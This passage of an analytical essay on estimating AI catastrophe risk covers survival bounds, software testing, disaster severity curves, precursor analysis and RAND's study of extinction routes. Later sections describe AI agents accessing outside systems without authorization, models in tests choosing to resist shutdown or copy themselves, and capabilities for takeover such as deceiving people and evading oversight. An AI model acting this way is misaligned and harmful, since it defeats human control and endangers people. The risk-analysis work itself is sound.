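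A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post about the framework, called the framework "useless" because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success on each trial is unrealistic, but replies that his results depend more on the choice of inputs than on the model of repeated trials. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but the analyst must still pick the most important input from weak evidence, as Davidson says he did.

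The framework also leaves out how capable AI has become, so its result is only a starting point, and direct evidence about the technology can quickly outweigh a prior of this kind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

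### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity's survival to date is the longest record of a catastrophe not happening. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to put an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the risks from known causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would leave those out.

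They assume that the yearly extinction rate, μ, has been constant. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a risk that runs continuously. Modern human fossils from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting that long. If it had been 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The authors therefore consider it likely that the natural risk is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. (The rule of three gives a 95% bound in between, 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000.)

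An older starting point tightens the bounds. Fossils from Morocco that may also be modern humans are about 315,000 years old, and counting from them lowers the likely bound to 1 in 137,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000, but this assumes that earlier species faced the same risk as *Homo sapiens*. Over a century, a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to 0.11%, and 1 in 870,000 a year to 0.01%.

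Other records agree with this bound. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, far below the bound, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Only the rate of large volcanic eruptions seems to conflict with the bound. A recent estimate is one every 17,000 years, more often than the strictest bound would allow if each one ended humanity. Such eruptions evidently don't, since people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

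This bound does not limit the risk from a new technology, because it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the whole period. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not exist for almost all of it. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes.

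Their formula also works when the rate varies, but then it limits only the average rate over the period, so 200,000 years without extinction are compatible with a very high risk in the most recent century. For the 80 or so years since the first nuclear weapons, the same calculation rules out yearly extinction risks above about 3% by the 10% standard, and above 17% by the one-in-a-million standard. For superhuman AI, t is zero, so the formula gives a survival probability of 1 at any rate and cannot rule out any level of risk.

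### The survivorship objection

One might object that people could only have found a record without human extinction. If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to examine the record. Everyone who examines it therefore belongs to a species that has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this the anthropic shadow in 2010. In its strongest form, the argument implies that survival is no evidence of safety.

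Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone could study the record, and recalculated the bounds using only histories in which humans passed it. If the step could happen by chance at any time, the correction is small. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the likely bound loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the strict one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

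When the extinction rate is high, the species that develop science usually do so early, because few survive long enough to do it later. Suppose that species like ours typically last 1,000 years and typically need a million years to develop science. The few that succeed will typically be only about 1,000 years old at that point. Scientists whose species has existed for 200,000 years are therefore probably not living in such a dangerous world.

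The correction becomes severe only if science cannot arrive early. If it always takes, say, 195,000 years, then every species with scientists has survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of the record are informative. The authors find this implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, they put the chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (it is closer to 1 in 500 million). Anyone who explains our existence by such luck should also allow that science could have arrived early by luck. They add that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, while this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The timing was evidently not fixed, since it varied by more than 100,000 years.

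One can also question whether to make the correction. A patient who wakes up after an operation could not have observed her own death, but waking up is still some evidence that the operation was safe. If she thought beforehand that it might kill either half of patients or only 1%, she now has good reason to lean towards 1%. To ignore that evidence, she would have to treat her survival as something she knew before the operation.

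Among AI catastrophes, the objection applies only to extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of one from the history books is ordinary evidence. In the calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, survival counts in full once people can study the record, and they could do that before they built nuclear weapons.

### Testing without failures

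Engineers who certify aircraft software have long had to prove that a fatal failure will almost never happen. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed, so engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

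If the tests produce no failures, the rule of three applies with hours as trials. A thousand hours without a failure support an upper bound of about 3 failures per 1,000 hours, and nothing much lower. The software may be far more reliable than that, but the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood says, in a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, that nobody could confirm such extreme reliability in an acceptable time even if a system reached it. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

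Engineers have tried to get around this by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate drops as they fix its faults. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend to estimate how many repairs the program would need to be reliable enough for a ten-hour flight. It would need 23, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Both figures assume that the trend continues far beyond what the experimenters observed.

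Another approach is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, all three will fail together on one input in a billion. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. Multiplying the failure rate of an AI system by that of a second AI that monitors it would raise the same problem.

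AI developers can run far more copies of a system than aircraft engineers can. A million copies could complete three billion hours in about four months. But if a million copies are also in use, the risk grows as fast as the evidence. To show with 95% confidence that next year's chance of catastrophe is below 1%, the developer needs a record without a catastrophe about 300 times as large as next year's use, whatever the number of copies. At a constant level of use, that takes about 300 years. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs much faster in tests than in use. A system that receives one input a month in use, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing. Few AI systems work like that, and the tests would have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange when the failure is a global catastrophe.

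### When the system changes between trials

All these calculations assume that p is the same on every trial. Butler and Finelli note that if p changes over time, engineers need even more testing, because they must estimate the failure rate separately for each point in time. AI changes quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, often become too easy within two years of release. A record of no catastrophes from three years ago therefore comes largely from systems that differ from today's.

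Suppose that there have been ten generations of AI and no catastrophe. One person thinks that every generation carries a 1% risk. Another thinks that the first ten were too weak to cause a catastrophe and that the eleventh will carry a 20% risk. The first person's theory gave the clean record a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The second person's gave it 100%. The record therefore favours the more alarming theory, by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. That is very weak support, but it is certainly not evidence against it. (Someone who had predicted a 20% risk from the fifth generation onwards would be in more trouble, since six clean generations would then have had only a 26% chance.)

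Davidson's framework addresses this problem by letting the analyst choose the date from which failures start to count. For AGI, he mostly used 1956, when the field began, but also tried 2000, roughly when researchers could first afford as much computing power as a human brain uses. For catastrophe, the count should start when AI first became able to cause one. If that has not happened yet, n is zero and the estimate is just the starting probability.

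An analyst who is unsure whether the next generation of systems will resemble the last ten can average over the two possibilities. Suppose she starts with a 1% risk per generation and thinks each possibility is equally likely. If the next generation resembles the last ten, Davidson's formula with v = 1 gives 1/110, or 0.91%. If it is something new, the estimate stays at 1%. The average is 0.95%, so ten generations without a catastrophe have lowered her estimate by about 0.05 percentage points. She could learn more from the non-fatal incidents those systems caused.

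## Extrapolating from smaller disasters and near misses

An analyst can estimate the probability of a catastrophe from smaller events in two ways. She can record how often disasters of each size occur and extend the pattern to larger ones, or she can collect near misses and estimate how likely each was to become a catastrophe.

### How frequency falls with size

A severity distribution describes how quickly the frequency of disasters falls as their size increases. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated one from recorded history in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from Wikipedia's lists and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that had killed at least 0.1% of humanity, 51 of them since 1500. Seventeen killed at least 1% in under a decade, and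 eleven of those came after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

He reports that, for death rates above 1%, the probability of a catastrophe is roughly inversely proportional to its death rate. A catastrophe with a 10% death rate would then occur once every 500 years on average, which gives about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

His wording leaves it unclear whether 1/r describes events of about size r or of at least size r. A draft of the essay, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists the 17 events. If 1/r described events of about size r, as many events would have killed 10% to 100% of humanity as killed 1% to 10%, so about half of the 17 should have killed more than 10%. If it describes events of at least size r, about one in ten should have killed that many. Only two did, the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%), so the formula must mean "at least r".

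Both plagues came before 1500. The deadliest fast event since then, the Second World War, killed 3.1% of the world's population, so the estimate of 0.002 a year is an extrapolation from smaller events. Counting directly gives two events in roughly 2,250 years, or 0.0009 a year, less than half the extrapolated rate.

The extrapolation depends on the tail exponent, usually written α. If the frequency of events of at least size r is proportional to 1/r^α, then events at least ten times as large are 10^α times as rare. Steinhardt's formula has α = 1. One can estimate α from a list of events by dividing the number of events by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes, with each size expressed as a multiple of the smallest size counted (here 1%). This gives about 1.4 for all 17 events and about 2.7 for the 11 since 1500. Rough notes at the end of the draft, which are not Steinhardt's published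 view, suggest 2. Each calculation in the table starts from a rate of one event in 50 years that kills at least 1%.

| Exponent | Basis | Kills at least 10% | Kills everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Steinhardt's formula | Once in 500 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1.4 | Fit to all 17 events | Once in 1,300 years | Once in 32,000 years |
| 2 | Notes in the draft | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
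| 2.7 | Fit to the 11 events since 1500 | Once in 25,000 years | Once in 13 million years |

The two fitted lists differ by only six events, but those six include both of the great plagues. Even if an analyst accepts a frequency of 0.002 a year for disasters with a death rate of 10%, and extrapolates only from there to 100%, the result is 2% a century if frequency falls as 1/r and 0.2% if it falls as 1/r².

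Humanity's long survival counts against extending the 1/r curve all the way to extinction. The curve would imply one extinction every 5,000 years, or about 40 in the 200,000 years humans have existed. Perhaps the world was safer before cities and long-distance trade let wars and plagues spread, or perhaps the curve drops more steeply near extinction because the last survivors are the hardest to kill. We can't tell which from this list of disasters, because the largest killed only 27% of the population.

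The formula also fails at the lower end. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counts 0.08. He suggests that historians may have missed some smaller disasters, or that the true curve has a different shape. The rate may also have changed over time. Famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, a drop he attributes partly to better food production. None of his 17 events began after 1945, but at a rate of 0.02 a year, a gap that long would have about a 20% chance of occurring, so it is weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

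These figures do not measure the risk from AI, because AI caused none of the events behind them. Steinhardt expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% for the next 25 years. He argues that the worst disasters came from large natural events, from self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to, and from coordinated groups of people. AI, he says, can copy itself and could learn to coordinate. That is a reason to expect some increase, but the figure of 10 points is his judgment.

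### Fat tails and the limit of world population

The average toll of past disasters can be a poor guide to future ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the average toll was 4.9 million because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths.

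They call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that its tail follows a power law like the one above. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, they estimate 1/α at 1.62, so α is about 0.62. An epidemic ten times as deadly is then only about four times as rare, and each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected number of deaths than the step before. If the sizes had no limit, the average would be infinite. In practice, the average of any record depends mainly on whether it includes one of the largest epidemics.

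Cirillo and Taleb therefore object to comparing epidemics with falls from ladders by their average death tolls, since a single epidemic, unlike a single ladder accident, can multiply the yearly total. For the same reason, the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst to come. With α at 0.62, there is about a 19% chance that the next period as long as the existing record will contain an event at least ten times as deadly as the worst so far. With α at 2, the chance is about 1%.

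*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) explains how a fat tail can arise even when the growth rate of an epidemic varies only moderately. An epidemic that grows at rate g for a time t multiplies by e^(gt). If the chance that g exceeds some value falls exponentially, as e^(−λg), then the chance that the epidemic multiplies by more than x is x^(−λ/t). This is a power law whose exponent, λ/t, shrinks as the epidemic continues. Even a modest error in the estimated growth rate therefore makes the estimated number of deaths wrong by a huge amount.

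But the true average cannot be infinite, since no disease can kill more people than exist, which was 7.7 billion when Cirillo and Taleb wrote. They transform the data so that this limit moves to infinity, fit the tail to the transformed data, and convert the result back. With a population of H, and ignoring a small correction for the minimum size, a toll of Y becomes −H × ln(1 − Y/H). A toll of 150 million becomes about 151 million, so the transformation barely changes the historical record. Half the population, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity.

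The limit on deaths makes the average for epidemics above the threshold finite. The corrected average is 20.1 million deaths, well above the recorded average of 13.9 million. But the limit doesn't determine how likely an epidemic is to come near it. Cirillo and Taleb stress that a tail with a very high limit and a tail with none look the same in any realistic sample, so researchers can't use the data to check the shape of the curve at the death tolls that matter most for extinction.

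The data may not even establish that the tail is fat. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal curve to the same 72 epidemics, and it fitted about as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so very large events are possible but eventually become much rarer than under a power law. When he simulated 72 log-normal epidemics, they passed the same graphical checks for a fat tail as the real ones. A power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics, but the log-normal was significantly better once he included those with fewer than about 350,000 deaths. His fitted power-law exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum size, as it would with log-normal data.

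Corral's power law and log-normal curves are close together over most of the historical record but separate beyond it. Among epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people, the power law implies that 3.1% would kill 770 million or more, a tenth of the population in 2020, while the log-normal implies 0.5%. For 7.7 billion deaths, the figures are 1.4% and 0.06%, a factor of 24. Neither curve includes the limit set by population. Reporting only the better-fitting curve hides most of the uncertainty.

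Epidemics at least have a 2,500-year record and a cause that works in much the same way in small and large outbreaks. AI incidents have neither, and none of the curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to them passed a statistical test. A fatal self-driving car crash is not a small version of an AI takeover, so knowing exactly how often such crashes happen would not help much in estimating how often takeovers would.

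### Precursor events

A near miss is more informative when it begins with the same steps as the catastrophe. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The reactor was running at 9% power, and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was near full power. The operators took more than two hours to shut off the leak, and about half of the core melted.

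Engineers call the first of these events a precursor. Their basic formula is:

yearly rate of accidents = yearly rate of precursors × chance that a precursor escalates

Analysts can estimate the rate of a rare accident by multiplying how often a precursor occurs by the probability that it leads to the accident. If there are several kinds of precursor, they do this for each and add up the results. Suppose that a valve sticks open twice a year across a country's reactors, that operators fail to notice in time on one occasion in ten, and that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The accident rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. Analysts can calculate this before any meltdown has happened, because stuck valves are common enough to count, and engineers can test pumps and watch operators in simulators.

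The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long reviewed operating events in this way, using diagrams of everything that could follow from a fault. Its Reactor Safety Study first applied this technique on a large scale in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the technique is hard to transfer to AI because it depends on engineers identifying in advance most of the ways a system can fail. An AI system that does many kinds of work in an open environment can fail in ways that nobody listed, and its errors may be hard to spot.

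### AI agents in outside systems

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Much of this happened in tests or training. These incidents are plausible precursors, since an AI that escaped human control would probably have to get out of the computers its developers meant it to use.

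To apply the formula, an analyst first has to choose what to count. If 100 agents break into two companies during one faulty test, that could be one incident, two break-ins or 100 misbehaving agents. The best unit is usually an event that could escalate independently of the others. By that standard, this example is probably one precursor, because a single mistake in setting up the test caused all the break-ins. Press reports and company disclosures often use different units, so adding up their figures can count the same event several times.

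The analyst also needs to know how many opportunities for an incident there were. Five incidents in a thousand long agent runs would be alarming, while five in a billion would make them extremely rare. Developers know roughly how many runs they have made, but a count of public disclosures does not include that number. If the number of runs doubles every few months, incidents can become more frequent even while each run becomes safer.

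Disclosure distorts the count of intrusions, because a developer can report only those it notices and a victim may never learn that the intruder was an AI. Companies that look hardest will therefore seem to have the most dangerous systems. The reported rate can also jump without any change in what agents do, because companies search their old logs after a widely publicised case and find others.

Tests can overstate or understate the rate of incidents in everyday use. A test of hacking ability may instruct an agent to attack a target, switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers face, and give the agent unusually long to work, all of which make an intrusion more likely. But testers also tend to watch closely and can stop the run, while the public may use the same system far more often, with less supervision and sometimes with criminal aims. Developers also fix the faults that led to an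 incident, so last year's rate was measured under safeguards that have since changed.

Even with a perfect count of five independent precursors in a year, the true yearly rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.6 to 12. The other factor in the formula, the chance of escalation, is far more uncertain.

To become a catastrophe, an intrusion would have to go through the remaining steps of an inside-view model, such as gaining the means to do enormous harm and defeating people's attempts to stop it. Nobody has failure rates for these steps like the ones engineers have for pumps. None of five precursors escalated, but by the zero-event formula this shows only that the chance of escalation is probably below 45%. That is compatible with a chance of one in 1,000, which at five precursors a year implies a 0.5% yearly risk, and with a chance of one in a million, which implies 0.0005%.

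More detailed reports could narrow this down somewhat. If investigators recorded how often an intruding agent also hid its actions, copied itself elsewhere or resisted being shut down, analysts would have frequencies for some of the middle steps. Jackson and colleagues describe the Bayesian network, which could use such data. It is a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it and changes as evidence arrives. They warn that experts find it difficult to supply reliable numbers for it. They also describe how Wisakanto and colleagues adapted reactor-style assessment to AI, placing risks in broad bands and recording the assumptions behind them. Bands reflect the uncertainty here better than a single figure, but two policies that an analyst wants to compare may fall into the same band.

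Precursor analysis covers only catastrophes that begin with the precursor. For example, an estimate based on unauthorized intrusions leaves out catastrophes caused by a terrorist who uses an AI system in ways its developer allows.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers can estimate the rate of some precursors before they release a system. A test might have a thousand questions, while the public may ask billions, so a behaviour that never appears in the test can still be common enough to matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting such behaviour from the test.

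Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. For each question in the test, the researchers measured the probability of the dangerous answer, even when it was far too small for the answer to appear. The highest of these probabilities grew with the number of questions, and its logarithm shrank towards zero along a power law.

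Suppose that the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁶ chance. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 questions and about 3.4 for 100,000. The worst of the 100,000 questions would then produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts. The trend is fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test because the aim is to predict the extremes rather than the average question.

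They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written questions for each. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. Here too, a curve that describes ordinary cases well can badly underestimate the extremes. A log-normal curve fitted to all the questions did worse than their method, underestimating the danger 72% of the time compared with 34%.

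Many small probabilities can also add up to a large one. If each of a million questions has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, at least one such answer is almost certain. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability for one question. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single question is likely to produce a dangerous answer.

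They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the model's background instructions, as companies do when adapting a model for customers, and again predicted the extremes from a small sample. On individual questions, the average error in the predicted highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal curve. But these were multiple-choice questions with two answers, and a model that picks "resist shutdown" from a list might not resist shutdown when it has real tools.

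The longest extrapolations in the study covered a factor of about 1,000. Going from a thousand test questions to a billion in use would require a factor of a million, and the researchers had no way to check the method that far out. They also assumed that the public would ask the same kinds of question as the testers. But criminals look for questions that get harmful answers and share them, and customers find uses that no tester thought of. A forecast that is accurate for the test questions can therefore still miss the behaviour that causes harm.

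The method can help estimate the rate of precursors in the precursor formula, but it cannot estimate the chance of escalation, because much more has to happen before a correct set of instructions for a nerve agent leads to an attack, and far more before it leads to the death of a tenth of humanity.

### Asking underwriters to price scenarios

Insurers already have to put figures on disasters that have never happened. In one exercise under the American terrorism insurance programme, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for AI.

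One team would write a detailed account of an AI disaster, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and the losses it would cause. An agency would multiply the two to get an expected yearly loss and combine it with the losses from events that have already occurred. It would then publish the result and commission another scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway.

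The aim is to correct the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, so its expected cost is $1 billion a year. Without the scenario, an analyst who recognises only a fifth of that risk would underestimate the expected cost by $800 million a year. The paper proves a general version of this result, but the proof compares the analyst's estimates with the underwriters' estimates, which it assumes are correct on average. The hard question is whether underwriters can be right on average about disasters nobody has seen, and the paper reports no trial that would test this.

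The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because insurers mainly had to estimate what the bomb would cost. They could calculate this from the buildings they insure near that street corner. They did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was, and the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is what everyone disagrees about.

Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate could still help, since people may find it easier to doubt a vivid story they did not write. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that sceptical underwriters could give an apocalyptic scenario a probability close to zero, but acknowledge that anxious ones could give it a high probability and push a regulator into banning something harmless. Writing out the steps in the scenario would at least let the two sides see which step they disagree about and where somebody could intervene.

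The prices are hard to add up. A scenario with a named city, weapon and date is only one of countless variations, so its probability is tiny. If the underwriters instead price whole families of similar attacks, the families must not overlap, or the total will count some disasters twice. The model also treats disasters as independent, although the paper notes that one successful attack may inspire others and that a power grid failure can cause many other failures. It also assumes that the average loss is finite. That is true of deaths, which cannot exceed the population, but with a tail as fat as the one Cirillo and Taleb found, a few scenarios near that limit could make up most of the total.

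The total omits disasters that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI with harmful aims might choose one of these, since it could learn which scenarios people had prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but outside experts then couldn't check the underwriters' figures.

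## Physical limits on ways of killing everyone

An analyst can reject some scenarios on physical grounds, even without a record of similar disasters. Physicists used such arguments when people feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The analyst takes one route, a specific physical means of killing people, and works out how much it would need of whatever is scarce: energy, material, time, or reach (the share of people it can get to). She then compares that amount with what exists or what somebody could make. If the route needs far more than that, she can give it a low probability, but only for the outcome she tested.

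The explosions from today's nuclear weapons could not kill everyone, leaving aside fallout and changes to the climate. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. If each one destroyed everything in an area of 100 square kilometres, which is more than most of them could, together they would destroy 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the Earth's land. But people are concentrated in cities, and that area could contain a large part of humanity, so the calculation doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. The result also depends on the number of warheads, which was more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s and could be that high again.

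Ruling out one way of killing everyone lowers the total probability of extinction by at most that method's share. Suppose the analyst gives extinction by AI a 1% chance, with 0.1 percentage points from nuclear weapons, 0.5 from pathogens and 0.4 from everything else. If she learns that nuclear weapons cannot cause extinction, her total should fall by at most 0.1 points, to 0.9%. It should fall by less if an AI trying to kill everyone might switch to pathogens after finding nuclear weapons insufficient.

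She also needs a complete list of the ways everyone could be killed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces six kinds of AI risk step by step from the initial hazard to the harm: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Loss of control could lead to deaths by almost any means, so it does not fit neatly into a list of weapons.

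### RAND's three routes

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, applies this method to AI. Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

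RAND researchers considered three ways AI might start a nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical signals, or it could take over weapons systems without authorization. But they expect some people to survive even if an AI launched every warhead. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The researchers found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, according to their report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

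The asteroid is an odd benchmark, since a smaller disaster might wipe out a species that depends on farming. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might kill all humans if they happened today. The comparison is evidence against extinction by nuclear winter, but it does not establish how much ash people could survive.

For pathogens, the team had to consider both how deadly a disease is and how many people it reaches. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The arithmetic is:

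survivors = population × (1 − reach × lethality)

If a disease infected 99.9% of 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of those it infected, about 9 million people would survive, including 8.2 million who never caught it. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, those 8.2 million would survive. The extinction question requires that fewer than one person in a million survive, so such a disease would have to infect more than 99.9999% of people.

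Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, so the main obstacle would be reaching everyone. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The people who run its power stations and data centres would also be dying, and the team expects that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

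The third route was to heat the planet deliberately. The team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI sped it up, because people would move to places that were still habitable, if necessary near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

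The required quantity in this scenario is within human reach, so the remaining obstacle is secrecy. An AI would have to organise an enormous chemical operation without governments noticing its purpose. The authors add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. They found it harder to give AI a role here than in the other scenarios, even though this one best satisfies the physical test.

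Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility". This describes the findings fairly, but it is a much weaker claim than the team's hypothesis that they would find no conclusive threat. They excluded one route to extinction, left another undecided, and found a third that may refute the hypothesis.

They also assessed the routes one at a time, although they say a capable attacker might well combine them. Nuclear weapons can therefore contribute to extinction even if they cannot cause it alone. A group of survivors large enough to rebuild could still die out, because a small population that has lost its industry is more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

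### Four capabilities

From these scenarios the team drew up a list of four things that an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not detect it in time
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

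The items are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would probably underestimate the total. An AI that could deceive people for years would probably also find it easier to get control of factories and to have people build the robots that would replace them. If the objective has a 10% chance, and each of the other three items has a 60% chance given the items before it, the total is 0.1 × 0.6³, or about 2%. That is more than 200 times the 1 in 10,000 that results from treating the four items as independent and giving each a 10% chance.

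The RAND report gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer writes that he and his coauthors doubted whether forecasts of extinction risk were of much use for policy. He argues against halting AI development because of the benefits people expect from it, and he recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would make the physical means of killing everyone scarcer for human attackers as well as for AI.

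Much of the list concerns what AI systems can do, which can change quickly. Axios reported in September 2026 that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This is good evidence about the near future but weak evidence about the risk by 2100, because it doesn't rest on a physical law.

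### An AI already in control

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND team pictured events in the wrong order, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone to take power. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants, and an AI could gain control in a similar way. In the comments, a defender of the argument adds that an AI in secure control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

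Rotterdam is a poor guide to what a takeover would require, because a German army had already invaded the country and could have destroyed other cities. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Most of the obstacles RAND found are things free people would do, such as monitoring the atmosphere, isolating their towns or refusing to maintain the machines. An AI that ran the government would also run the monitoring agencies. It could keep its human maintainers at work until it had replaced them, and have factories produce more of whatever was in short supply. Of the four capabilities, only the objective of causing extinction would still be in doubt.

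The study answers this objection only in part. Its authors deliberately asked a narrow question about means of killing. One commenter defends that choice and complains that the reply gives no concrete example of a method that RAND missed. The list of capabilities also covers some of what a takeover would require. But the authors did not assess how difficult a takeover would be, and the reply is right that they gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. One formula has room for both arguments:

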